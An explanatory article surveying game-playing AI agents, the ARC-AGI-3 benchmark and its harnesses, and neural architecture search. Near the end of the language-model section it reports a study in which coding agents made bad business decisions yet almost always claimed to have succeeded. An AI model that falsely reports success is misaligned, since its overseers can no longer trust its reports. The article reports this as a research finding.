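An agent that only imitates mediocre play will usually be mediocre itself. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for learning from bad play as well as good. The data came from DQN agents at every stage of training on 41 Atari games and totalled 4.1 billion steps. Each step is represented by 39 tokens: 36 for patches of the image, and one each for the total reward that followed, the action and the immediate reward.

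The network learns to predict the total reward R before it predicts the action. During play, the program shifts that prediction upwards and then asks for an action that fits it:

P(R | expert) ∝ P(R) · exp( 10 · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low) )

Suppose possible totals run from −20 to 100, and the network predicts a total of 0 with probability 0.8 and 24 with probability 0.2. The reweighting multiplies the odds of the higher total by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 20% to 65%. The agent then plays as the DQN agents did in their high-scoring games. A total with almost no predicted probability stays unlikely, so the agent doesn't aim for scores it hasn't learned to reach.

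A network with 200 million weights reached 126% of human level across the 41 games, averaged after excluding the best and worst quarters of results. The recorded play it learned from averaged 101%. Agents each trained on a single game scored higher still. Lee and colleagues trained only one copy of each multi-game model because the runs took so long, so small differences between the models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

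Larger networks performed better, which had often not been true of reinforcement-learning agents. Lee and colleagues also kept five games out of training, including Pong and Space Invaders, and report that the trained network adapted quickly to unfamiliar games with very little data. The trade-off looks similar to Gato's, in that specialists do better on familiar games but broad training helps an agent learn new ones.

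An IMPALA-style convolutional network trained on all the games at once with ordinary reinforcement learning came second among the multi-game methods. This agent and the transformer also differed in how they learned and where their data came from, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the transformer architecture.

### XLand and AdA

In 2021, DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team used only reinforcement learning to train agents on about 3.4 million tasks in XLand, a 3D world in which software generates the landscape, objects and goals. The tasks included getting one object next to another while an opponent tried to prevent it. The agents made some progress on nearly all the new tasks that people could do, including hide and seek. Their earlier training also clearly helped them learn further tasks. With about 30 minutes of additional training, they learned some complex tasks that agents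 starting from random weights did not learn at all.

AdA, short for "adaptive agent", followed in 2023. Its tasks have hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. The agent gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory between them, while its weights stay fixed. It might use the first attempt to find out which objects combine and the second to reach the goal directly. Because training rewarded the agent for doing well over all the attempts, it learned to experiment. Researchers call this meta-learning because the agent acquires a method for learning tasks.

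On hand-designed tasks that were new to it, AdA improved over a few attempts about as quickly as people did. DeepMind compared it mainly with people rather than with specialist agents. Of these agents, AdA comes closest to learning efficiency in the sense used here, but its tasks all share the same physics, controls and types of object, and it could not have attempted an Atari game.

AdA performed better when DeepMind gave it a larger network, a richer set of tasks or a longer memory that could hold several attempts. Its performance also depended on an automatic curriculum, which picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard.

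### In-context reinforcement learning on robot-arm tasks

AdA learns in context, meaning from what is in its memory or input, without any change to its weights. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *One for All*, prove that a transformer can run a standard reinforcement-learning update this way. Each layer carries out one round of

V_new(s) = V(s) + α Σ bₜ · κ(sₜ, s)

where V(s) is the value estimate for situation s, α is the step size, and bₜ is how far the estimate at step t fell short of its target. The function κ measures how similar two situations are, so an error in one also corrects the estimates for others like it.

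In the five-square corridor, an agent that goes right three times from square 2 gets rewards of −1, −1 and 9. If all the estimates start at 0, these are also the errors. Suppose α is 0.5, and similarity is 1 for the same square, 0.2 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. After one layer, the estimate for square 4 is 0.5 × (9 − 0.2) = 4.4, and for square 3 it is 0.5 × (−1 − 0.2 + 1.8) = 0.3. The coin already raises the estimate for square 3, which took a second trip with a plain table. Each additional layer repeats the update.

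The weights contain the update and the measure of similarity, and the input supplies the experience. The same weights can therefore handle different tasks if one measure of similarity suits them all. If a wall separated squares 3 and 4, treating them as similar would give the wrong answer, and adding layers would not fix that.

He and colleagues tested this on five simulated robot-arm tasks: picking up and placing an object, doing the same around a wall, putting an object on a shelf, sliding a plate and pressing a button. A transformer trained on one task transferred to others only when the similarity setting fitted the new task.

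The transformer in this experiment estimates how good a fixed policy is but does not choose actions, so the experiment covers only part of reinforcement learning. He and colleagues cite earlier work with stronger evidence about control. In that work, Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer on a simulated four-legged robot and found that it could adapt in context to other simulated bodies, and even to balancing a pole.

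### SIMA 2

SIMA 2 starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's general-purpose model. According to *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), training used three research environments and seven commercial games, including Valheim and No Man's Sky. The model first imitated people who played while following written instructions. It then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with an automatic check for success.

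Across the training games, SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players, though it remained weak at combat. Without the game training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. Since SIMA 2 is also a Flash-Lite model, nearly all of its skill at these tasks must come from the game training and not from the network's layout.

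As a harder test, the developers kept two games out of training. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 succeeded in at least some attempts at 26 of 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 1 did so at only two. ASKA, a Viking survival game, is a more informative test because it came out in 2024 and Gemini's training data probably contained much less about it. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 there by more than 10 points. On a subset of the tasks, people who had never played either game succeeded on their first attempts about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. But they got much better within two or three tasks, and the developers caution against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

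Tests on unseen games are less reliable when the training data includes material from those games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, points out that part of SIMA 1 had been trained on pictures from some of its supposedly unseen games.

DeepMind also tested SIMA 2 in worlds that Genie 3, another of its models, generated from text or a picture. These worlds looked like photographs of streets and countryside, unlike the games SIMA 2 was trained on. SIMA 2 could find its way to places the user named. DeepMind gives examples but no success rates, and walking to a visible landmark is one of the easier skills to transfer.

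Training on games reduced SIMA 2's general ability. Its scores were 8% lower than the original Gemini model's in coding, 15% lower in competition mathematics and 20% lower in science questions. The developers call these losses modest, but those in mathematics and science seem larger than that.

The SIMA 2 paper proposes letting the agent teach itself in new games. One Gemini model generates tasks, another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and the agent trains on the results. SIMA 2 learned new skills in the game ASKA this way. This method doesn't need a built-in score, but the agent's progress depends on how well a language model can judge video.

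NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* reports that the games researcher Julian Togelius called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train systems on multiple games had not succeeded. His assessment understates the success of Gato and the decision transformers, which did learn many games, but it is fair if success means playing an unfamiliar one.

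### Lumine and Lumine 2

ByteDance trained the first version of Lumine on a single game, the open-world role-playing game Genshin Impact. It started with Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that handles text and images, and trained it by imitation in three stages: 1,731 hours of human play, 200 hours of play with written instructions, and 15 hours with written reasoning. Lumine completed the game's five-hour opening storyline about as efficiently as people do.

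Without further training, it also played parts of two other games. It finished a 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves and the opening chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which takes about five hours. Both games share many features with Genshin Impact, including menus, quest markers and conversations, so this is weaker evidence of transfer than success in a racing game would be. Still, it shows that an agent can play a new game for hours after learning control from only one. By contrast, Kaneko (2026), in the Japanese games magazine *Automaton*, reports on a study in which 1,600 hours of Minecraft did not make an AI better at other games.

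*Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026), released in December, was trained on over 10,000 hours of play from 134 games. It was the first agent to complete whole stories in modern big-budget games, finishing the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23. It also finished Phantom Liberty, a Cyberpunk 2077 expansion that was absent from its training, and made hours of progress in other unseen games such as Phantom Blade Zero.

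In *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that Lumine 2 is based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and that 14 of the 35 games in its evaluation were new to it. The agent beat Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours, while an average player needs about 27 hours for the story. The developers did not publish success rates or retry counts for each game, so the agent's reliability is hard to judge. Kaneko describes it as rather clumsy and its performance as uneven across games.

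Phantom Liberty is a weaker test than a new game would be, because it keeps the controls, menus and combat of Cyberpunk 2077. The base model's training data may also have covered the expansion's plot and missions. Phantom Blade Zero is a better test of policy transfer, but the agent made progress in it without completing it.

Lumine 2's recurring failures suggest weaknesses in remembering what it has seen and in learning in context. Its developers conclude that pressing the right keys is no longer the main problem. The agent keeps the last 24 seconds in detail and a condensed record of several minutes. A person who discovers in hour two that an enemy is weak to fire can still use that in hour twenty, but Lumine 2 has no obvious way to do so unless the discovery stays in its record.

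### How much breadth of training explains

| Agent | How it learned | Source of the experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gato | Imitation | Mostly specialist reinforcement-learning agents |
| Multi-game decision transformer | Imitation, steered towards high rewards | DQN agents at all levels of skill |
| XLand agents and AdA | Reinforcement | Their own play |
| SIMA 2 | Imitation, then reinforcement | Mostly people, then its own play |
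| Lumine | Imitation | People |
| Lumine 2 | Mainly imitation | Over 10,000 hours of recorded play |

Imitation needs far less play than learning from scratch. Lumine 2 learned from ten thousand hours of play, a little over a year, compared with 45,000 years for OpenAI Five. It needed so little partly because its base model had already been trained on an enormous amount of text and pictures, which is also a form of broad training.

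None of the results for the large agents isolates the effect of the number of games. Between Lumine and Lumine 2, for instance, the developers changed the base model, the memory and the amount of data along with the number of games. Smaller experiments are more useful for measuring this effect.

*Stack more levels* (2026) trained Mario-playing agents with PPO on different numbers of levels, for the same total number of steps. An agent rewarded for running won 9.1% of unseen levels after training on 100 levels, 46.2% after 1,000, 63.0% after 10,000 and 64.8% after 50,000. An agent rewarded for killing enemies did worse with 50,000 levels than with 10,000, perhaps because it saw each level too rarely. The levels all belong to one game, as in CoinRun, but the effect of adding more is very large and comes from the data alone.

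*GameSmith* (2026) trained a small language model on a fixed number of recorded matches and varied how many families of games they came from. As the number of families increased from 4 to 23, the average score on a set of reasoning tests rose from 59.1 to 63.5, with most of the gain between 4 and 8. Variety therefore helped even without more data, though the improvement was modest and the tests were not games.

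In *Player-1* (2026), a stage of reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate on Minecraft tasks from 10.5% to 38.3%. The model's skills also transferred to shooting and browser games on which it had done no reinforcement learning. The network stayed the same, so its layout cannot explain the earlier, lower success rate. However, the gain might come from reinforcement learning itself rather than from variety in its training.

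*HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) observes that agents trained on many games often lose precision and become less reliable over long tasks, which fits Gato's weaker Atari scores. Skills can also transfer unevenly, even between very similar games. When *GameWAM* (2026) moved a Minecraft agent into VoxeLibre, an open-source game that closely resembles Minecraft, the agent chopped down a tree in 85% of attempts but killed a cow in only 10%.

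Training data probably explains more of the gains than network design does. The clearest evidence is Gemini's 3.2% without game training, and the Mario and Player-1 results also support this. The transformers in these agents came from language modelling and were not designed for a particular game. Design still matters for input and output formats and for memory. Formats built for one game prevent a network from learning another, so the claim that domain-specific design limits transfer is right about them. An agent also has to remember what it discovers in order to use it, and training on more games will not fix this if its memory lasts only a few minutes.

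## General-purpose language models in unfamiliar games

Language models not designed to play games now do well in games they have never encountered. After training on text, they go through reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, which teaches them to write out their reasoning before they act. A finished model is therefore a reinforcement-learning agent in the usual sense, because reward has shaped its policy. It also handles a far wider range of tasks than AlphaZero or Agent57, so its results in new games are direct evidence of how general such agents can be. These results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning alone, since much of the model's knowledge comes from text.

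New network designs probably explain little of this breadth. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, attributes the progress of language models between 2019 and 2024 to more data and compute, with the transformer architecture unchanged. But models that only predict text still do badly on Chollet's original ARC puzzles. The foundation credits later gains on those puzzles to models that reason at length before answering.

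### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. ARC Prize (2026) launched it on 25 March 2026 to test how efficiently an agent learns something new, which is the core of Chollet's measure of intelligence.

The agent receives a 64×64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. It can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move, and nothing changes until it acts. Nobody tells it what the keys do, which object it controls or how to win. The official prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise covers only how to reply.

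The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowing that keys open doors does not help. The designers also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used for official scores, and 55 are reserved for a competition.

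The score for each level is

(human actions / agent actions)²

where the human figure is roughly the median for the people who completed that level. If people take 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50, the most that ARC Prize allows, scores 4%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 has a weight of 5. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and takes twice as many actions on the last two therefore scores

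(1 + 2 + 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 5) / 15 = 55%

ARC Prize's stated human score of 100% means that people can finish every game, not that a typical person would get full marks. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent can reason for any length of time between moves, so the score measures how little experience it needs and doesn't account for compute.

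### Scores from March to December 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.5%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored below 0.5%. ARC Prize examined 160 recordings of these two models, and *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that they sometimes mistook a new game for one they knew from their training data, so knowledge from the web could hurt their performance as well as help it.

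OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes it as the first leading model to solve one of the games in a verified test, and puts the cost of the full evaluation at nearly $20,000. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 later scored 30.2%.

On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, each obtained with a different harness, the software that supplies the model's observations and memory. With the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes of its choice, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098. With a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% for $18,817 and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

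| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December figures come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which covers the results ARC Prize announced on 4 December. On 18 November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already reported GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100%.

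Many news reports in September compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that those two scores used different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, still a large improvement in about two months.

ARC Prize also found that Astra wrote compact descriptions of how each game worked. In one game, it used shorthand to record the current level, the direction of a central hub and the lengths of the mechanisms, and planned its moves from these notes. Astra built its model of the game in text while it played, with its weights fixed, whereas MuZero learns a model by adjusting its weights over millions of moves.

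ARC Prize also ran a competition on hidden games in which programs had no network access, so they could not call a company's model. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, but nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. The entry ran an open Qwen model, compressed to fit on one graphics processor, for nine hours. Its agents tested guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of moves, then kept files of the rules they had confirmed, the guesses they had rejected and scripts they could reuse.

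Frieder did not train any weights on the test games and credits the result to a combination of many design and training choices. Another system, described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), scored only 16.53% on hidden games under the same time limit. The large difference suggests that a modest model still needs a well-designed agent to do well in these games.

### What the harness contributes

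After GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July, OpenAI looked for causes outside the model and found two in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

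That limit is tight for these games. Each screen is a grid of 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the conversation holds only about 42 screens. People need about 50 actions to finish level 6 of one public game, so an agent that played as well would lose the level's first screens before reaching the end.

OpenAI switched on two existing settings, one that kept the model's reasoning between moves and another, called compaction, that summarised old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated a sixth as much text. The new score is not far below OpenAI's estimate for an average person. The public games are easier than those used for Sol's official score of 7.8%, so comparing 38.3% with 7.8% would exaggerate the effect of the settings.

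Memory also mattered more than extra reasoning for Astra. Constantin notes that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, but 96.7% with the provider adapter and reasoning effort set to "none". That run presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from how the adapter handled the conversation. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster with the adapter.

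NVIDIA (2026) reports an even larger gain with AVO, an agent system that gives a language model persistent memory, coding tools and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA says the system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, completing all 183 levels of the 25 public games.

The size of this gain is uncertain because the 30% appears to be the model's official score, which would come from the harder semi-private games. ARC Prize also refuses to treat public scores as a measure of progress, because anyone can study the public games while designing an agent. It released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. AVO's result shows that Opus 5 can solve the public games with the right support, but it doesn't show how well the same system would do on hidden ones.

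### Whether a harness is domain-specific design

A harness can be as specific to one game as AlphaZero's input planes are to chess. ARC Prize tested this by hiring researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then running those harnesses on games the researchers had not been given. In a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% either way. The Duke harness supplied a strategy that suited some games, so much of the intelligence in the successful runs came from its designers.

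Retained reasoning and compaction are different because they contain no strategy for any game. OpenAI already used both in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. Chollet makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. He acknowledges that companies may then compete with different settings, which he accepts if they report the settings and costs.

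By this standard, AVO is a borderline case. NVIDIA first used it to speed up programs for graphics processors and says it changed only the task-specific tools and evaluation for ARC-AGI-3. This reuse is better evidence of generality than a harness written for puzzle games would be. But someone designed the new tools, and tools can contain a lot of knowledge about a task.

General memory settings are closer to a recurrent network than to a chess encoding. OpenAI Five stored its memory in units inside the network, while a language-model agent keeps much of its memory as text outside the network. With the same weights and at maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other. This is strong evidence that architecture matters, if "architecture" includes the harness. It gives little support to the claim that *domain-specific* design is the main obstacle, because the missing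 part was general and most tasks need it.

### The Gemini 4 Minecraft run

In October, Faldor and colleagues gave four Gemini 4 Argon agents a new Minecraft world and a single objective, to defeat the Ender Dragon. The agents killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which they wrote 2,783 JavaScript programs and died 605 times. The run took far longer than any ARC-AGI-3 game, and the agents had to work out thousands of interdependent steps on their own.

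Each agent repeatedly wrote a short program, ran it and read the text output. The agents divided up the work through the game's chat and kept shared notes. Nineteen minutes in, one of them warned the others about a quirk in the crafting commands, and the fix later appeared in 655 programs. To find the underground stronghold that leads to the dragon, one agent threw two Eyes of Ender, which fly towards the stronghold, from different places. It calculated where their paths crossed and came within 43 metres of the right room.

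The agents received considerable help from Mineflayer, an open-source code library for Minecraft bots. Mineflayer handles basic actions such as digging and crafting, and a plugin plans routes around obstacles. Mineflayer also gives access to information that players cannot see, including blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state. It does not select the actions or their order. Faldor and colleagues chose Easy difficulty, on which monsters do less damage.

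Gemini also knew a great deal about Minecraft from its training data, but it did not always use that knowledge when it mattered. After about 13 hours, the agents opened the way to the dragon, which killed them 69 times. The way had been open for about eight hours before one of them pointed out that crystals on nearby pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, although guides to the game commonly tell players to destroy these crystals first.

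The Gemini agents played far less Minecraft than DreamerV3 and got much further, but they started with human knowledge and had much better controls. Faldor and colleagues describe the run as a test of turning knowledge into working programs, not of playing an unknown game. They report only one run, so the success rate is unknown.

### Prior knowledge, cost and speed

A language model may already know a famous game from its training data, which is a serious objection to counting a win as evidence of learning. GPT-5.6 Sol has also finished Pokémon FireRed using only the picture on the screen, but the web is full of guides to that game. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents on two fan-made Pokémon games. Leading models could recall less than 30% of the steps needed to progress in these games, so an agent has to learn the rest by playing.

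Another part of GameBoyWorlds tests whether practice in one game helps with another. It has five pairs of games, with both games in a pair taken from the same series, and 50 short tasks per game. An agent can practice in one game of a pair without a time limit, but gets no rewards, instructions or demonstrations. It then attempts tasks in both games, using only screen images and the console's buttons.

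To learn from this practice, Ashok and colleagues searched the recordings for moments that ended in something highly unfamiliar, on the theory that these reveal how a game works. If pressing a button beside a wall opened a hidden room, for example, the moves leading up to that discovery would be worth studying. A model then used these clips to write advice for later attempts. This worked better than learning a world model or trying to discover skills automatically, but Ashok and colleagues call it only a partial success. Learning from unguided play is still difficult, even for agents that start with a lot of general knowledge.

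ARC-AGI-3 better addresses the objection about prior knowledge, because its official games are hidden and have no close equivalents on the web, but it does not remove the problem entirely. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that companies' models had trained, deliberately or not, on many puzzles resembling its earlier tests. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3, which matched numbers to the correct colours in those puzzles although the prompt did not mention the colour code.

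Since March, companies have also been able to generate practice games in the ARC-AGI-3 format. If they did, the later scores would partly reflect training on similar tasks. The hidden games use a broader range of rules than the public ones, which should limit this benefit. But the designers of a model released in September could foresee the kind of test it would face, though not the specific games.

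Cost is a weaker objection. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. That is expensive for a puzzle a person could usually finish in well under an hour, but cheap compared with training a new agent for each game. The entire Minecraft run cost about $520 at list prices. Frieder's entry needed nine hours on a single processor, which would cost about $18 at an assumed $2 an hour. These figures exclude the cost of training the models.

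More reasoning can reduce the total cost. In the standard harness, Astra cost $48,090 at medium effort and $26,098 at maximum effort, because it planned better and needed fewer moves. The benchmark's scores don't measure how much computation each move took. An agent can match a person's number of actions while using far more computation than would be practical in many settings.

Slow control is a more serious limitation. ARC-AGI-3 waits for each move, as do most of the games in which general-purpose models have done well. OpenAI also cites Sol's win in a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, but that is a turn-based card game too. Minecraft doesn't pause while an agent thinks, and each Gemini player had a program running only about 40% of the time.

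Agents can reduce this problem by writing code that reacts for them. Gemini wrote one program that kept a player afloat while the model worked on something else. This approach works well when a library such as Mineflayer supplies exact positions and reliable controls. It would be much harder in a racing game that offered only a picture and a steering wheel. SIMA 2 and Lumine 2, which act directly on video, still have an advantage in such games.

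In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus welcomes the model's use of symbolic descriptions, which he has long argued for, but says nobody yet knows how robust this ability is. He expects more trouble in open-ended tasks than in tasks whose answers a computer can check. ARC-AGI-3 has no instructions, but it confirms when an agent completes a level.

An experiment with 2025 models shows how an agent can fail without that kind of feedback. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran gave coding agents a command line and asked them to run parts of a fictional company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% on simple tasks, but it and GPT-5 did much worse as the number of constraints grew. Told to buy only from American suppliers, one agent searched company names for words such as "American" instead of checking addresses. The software reported errors in the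 code but not bad business decisions, and the agents almost always claimed to have succeeded.

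## Experiments with automated architecture search

Researchers developed neural architecture search (NAS) mainly for image recognition, and only a few have used it on reinforcement-learning agents.

### Search space, method and evaluation

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides architecture search into three parts. The search space is the set of candidate networks, the search method chooses which of them to try, and the evaluation method estimates how good each one is.

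Most search spaces are far too large to test completely, so designers often search only for a small block of layers, called a cell, and stack copies of it in a layout they choose by hand.

### A controller that learns to design networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, treated the design of a network as a game. The player is a recurrent network called the controller, and its moves are design choices. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. Each round has four steps:

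1. The controller describes a network one choice at a time. For each layer, it picks a filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64, and the earlier layers that feed into it.
2. The program builds this network and trains it on 45,000 photographs, going through them 50 times.
3. It tests the network on 5,000 other photographs. The reward R is the best accuracy in the last five passes, cubed.
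4. It adjusts the controller's weights in proportion to (R − b) · ∇ log P, where P is the probability that the controller gave to its choices and b is a running average of earlier results. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of change that increases log P fastest.

Choices that lead to above-average networks therefore become more likely. Suppose the controller gives filter heights of 3 and 5 a probability of 0.5 each. It picks 3, and the network's accuracy is 0.94, when the average has been about 0.92. The cubes of these accuracies are 0.831 and 0.779, so R − b is 0.052. With a step size of 1, the probability of picking 3 rises only to 0.513.

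Each trained network's result changes the controller only slightly, so the search requires training many networks. Zoph and Le trained 12,800, running 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the duration as two weeks, which is about 11,200 GPU-days. After further tuning of its training settings, the best network had an error rate of 3.65%. This was slightly better than earlier networks of a similar design, but another hand-designed network had already reached 3.46%.

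### Evolution

An evolutionary search keeps a population of networks instead of training a controller. In the version that Esteban Real and colleagues published in 2018, the program first trains and scores a set of random networks. It then picks a few members at random, copies the best one and makes one small change to the copy, such as replacing a pooling layer (which summarises neighbouring values) with a convolution. It trains and scores the new network, adds it to the population and removes the oldest member.

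The program removes the oldest member rather than the worst, so a mediocre network that scored well once by luck soon disappears. Its design survives only if its descendants also score well when the program trains them.

### Differentiable search

A controller or an evolutionary search learns only one number from each trained network. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, get more information by making the choice of design adjustable in the same way as the weights. Instead of picking one operation for each connection in a cell, their network runs all the candidates and mixes their outputs:

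mixed output = Σ pₒ · o(x), with pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(αₒ′)

Here x is the input, o is a candidate operation and αₒ measures how strongly the search favours that operation. The second sum runs over all the candidates, so the shares pₒ add up to 1.

Suppose a connection has two candidates, a convolution and an operation that passes its input through unchanged. For an input of 2, the convolution outputs 6 and the other operation outputs 2. Both α values start at 0, so each candidate has a share of 0.5 and the mixed output is 4. If a higher output would reduce the network's error, the search can raise the convolution's α. When that α reaches 1 and the other is still 0, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and the mixed output is about 4.9. At the end, the search keeps the convolution and drops the other operation.

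The α values and the weights have different goals:

minimise L_val(w*(α), α), where w*(α) minimises L_train(w, α)

The weights w should give a low error on the training data (L_train), while the design α should give a low error on separate validation data (L_val) once the weights have adapted to it. Training the weights fully after every change of design would be too slow, so DARTS alternates between small updates to the weights and to the design. When Liu and colleagues adjusted both the weights and the design on the same data, the resulting networks did worse than networks picked by random search.

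The mixed network differs from the one people eventually use. In the example, the output rises from 4.9 to 6 when the program drops the second candidate. Other layers may also have adapted to the mixture. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They discard all the weights from the search, build a larger network from the chosen cell and train it from scratch.

### Weight sharing and the fall in cost

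*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that earlier searches trained every candidate fully, measured its accuracy and then threw its weights away. In the paper's method, ENAS, one large network contains all the candidates as parts. If two candidates both use a 3×3 convolution in layer 4 after the same earlier layer, they use the same convolution weights. The program alternates between training these shared weights and training a controller to pick good candidates from the large network.

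One of their search spaces contained about 1.6 × 10²⁹ networks, yet each search took less than 16 hours on a single GPU. Sharing weights among candidates saves computation but makes their evaluation less accurate, because the shared weights may not suit any candidate perfectly. A candidate can therefore perform badly during the search but well when trained alone.

| Search | Method | Search cost in GPU-days | Error on CIFAR-10 |
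| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zoph and Le | Trained controller | About 11,200 | 3.65% |
| NASNet | Trained controller, cells | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution, cells | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | Trained controller, shared weights | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS | Gradient descent, shared weights | 4 | 2.76% |

NASNet, the follow-up to Zoph and Le's work, trained its controller with PPO because this was faster and more stable, according to *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017). AmoebaNet-B came from Real's evolutionary search. The costs are only roughly comparable because the GPUs differed. DARTS's 4 GPU-days cover four searches, but not the day for choosing among the resulting cells or the day and a half for the final training.

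The error rates also reflect changes in training. The four later networks were trained with cutout, which blanks out a random square of each photograph so that the network cannot rely on any single part. Liu and colleagues list a related network, AmoebaNet-A, with an error of 3.34% as published and 3.12% in their setup with cutout. The same cell's error fell by 0.22 percentage points without further search.

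### How well random search does

Random search is the obvious control for a more sophisticated search method, but early comparisons tried few random networks. Liu and colleagues tried 24 from their own search space, and the best had an error of 3.29%, compared with 2.76% for DARTS. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much compute as DARTS and stopped training unpromising candidates early, which left compute to start many more. The best network they found had an error of 2.85%, slightly lower than that of ENAS.

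This cut DARTS's lead from 0.53 percentage points to 0.09, or nine of the 10,000 test photographs. The DARTS network's error varied by about that much between training runs. Li and Talwalkar also combined random search with shared weights. This version did about as well as DARTS on CIFAR-10 and beat the published NAS results on Penn Treebank, a test of predicting the next word.

They then checked 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at leading conferences since 2018. None provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Most reported only the best network found, presumably from a single search, so readers could easily mistake a lucky run for a better method.

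Random search can do this well only if the search space is full of good networks. Designers had chosen operations that already worked in image recognition and fixed how the cells were stacked, so they had built much of the expert knowledge into the search space before the search began. Similarly, Antoine Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that the search space and training tricks explained much of the gain that researchers had credited to search methods.

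### Why searching for agents is harder

Architecture search is harder for reinforcement-learning agents because their scores are noisy, runs are long, and training error is a poor indicator of how well an agent plays.

The noise arises because the agent collects its own data. A lucky discovery early in training can lead to much better experience later, so two runs with the same network can achieve very different returns. Suppose two networks have true average returns of 100 and 105, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 20. If a search trains each network once, the better one scores higher only 57% of the time. Raising this to 95% takes about 87 runs of each. In image recognition, the DARTS network's error varied by only 0.09 points between runs, so one run each would nearly always be enough to distinguish it from a network half a point worse.

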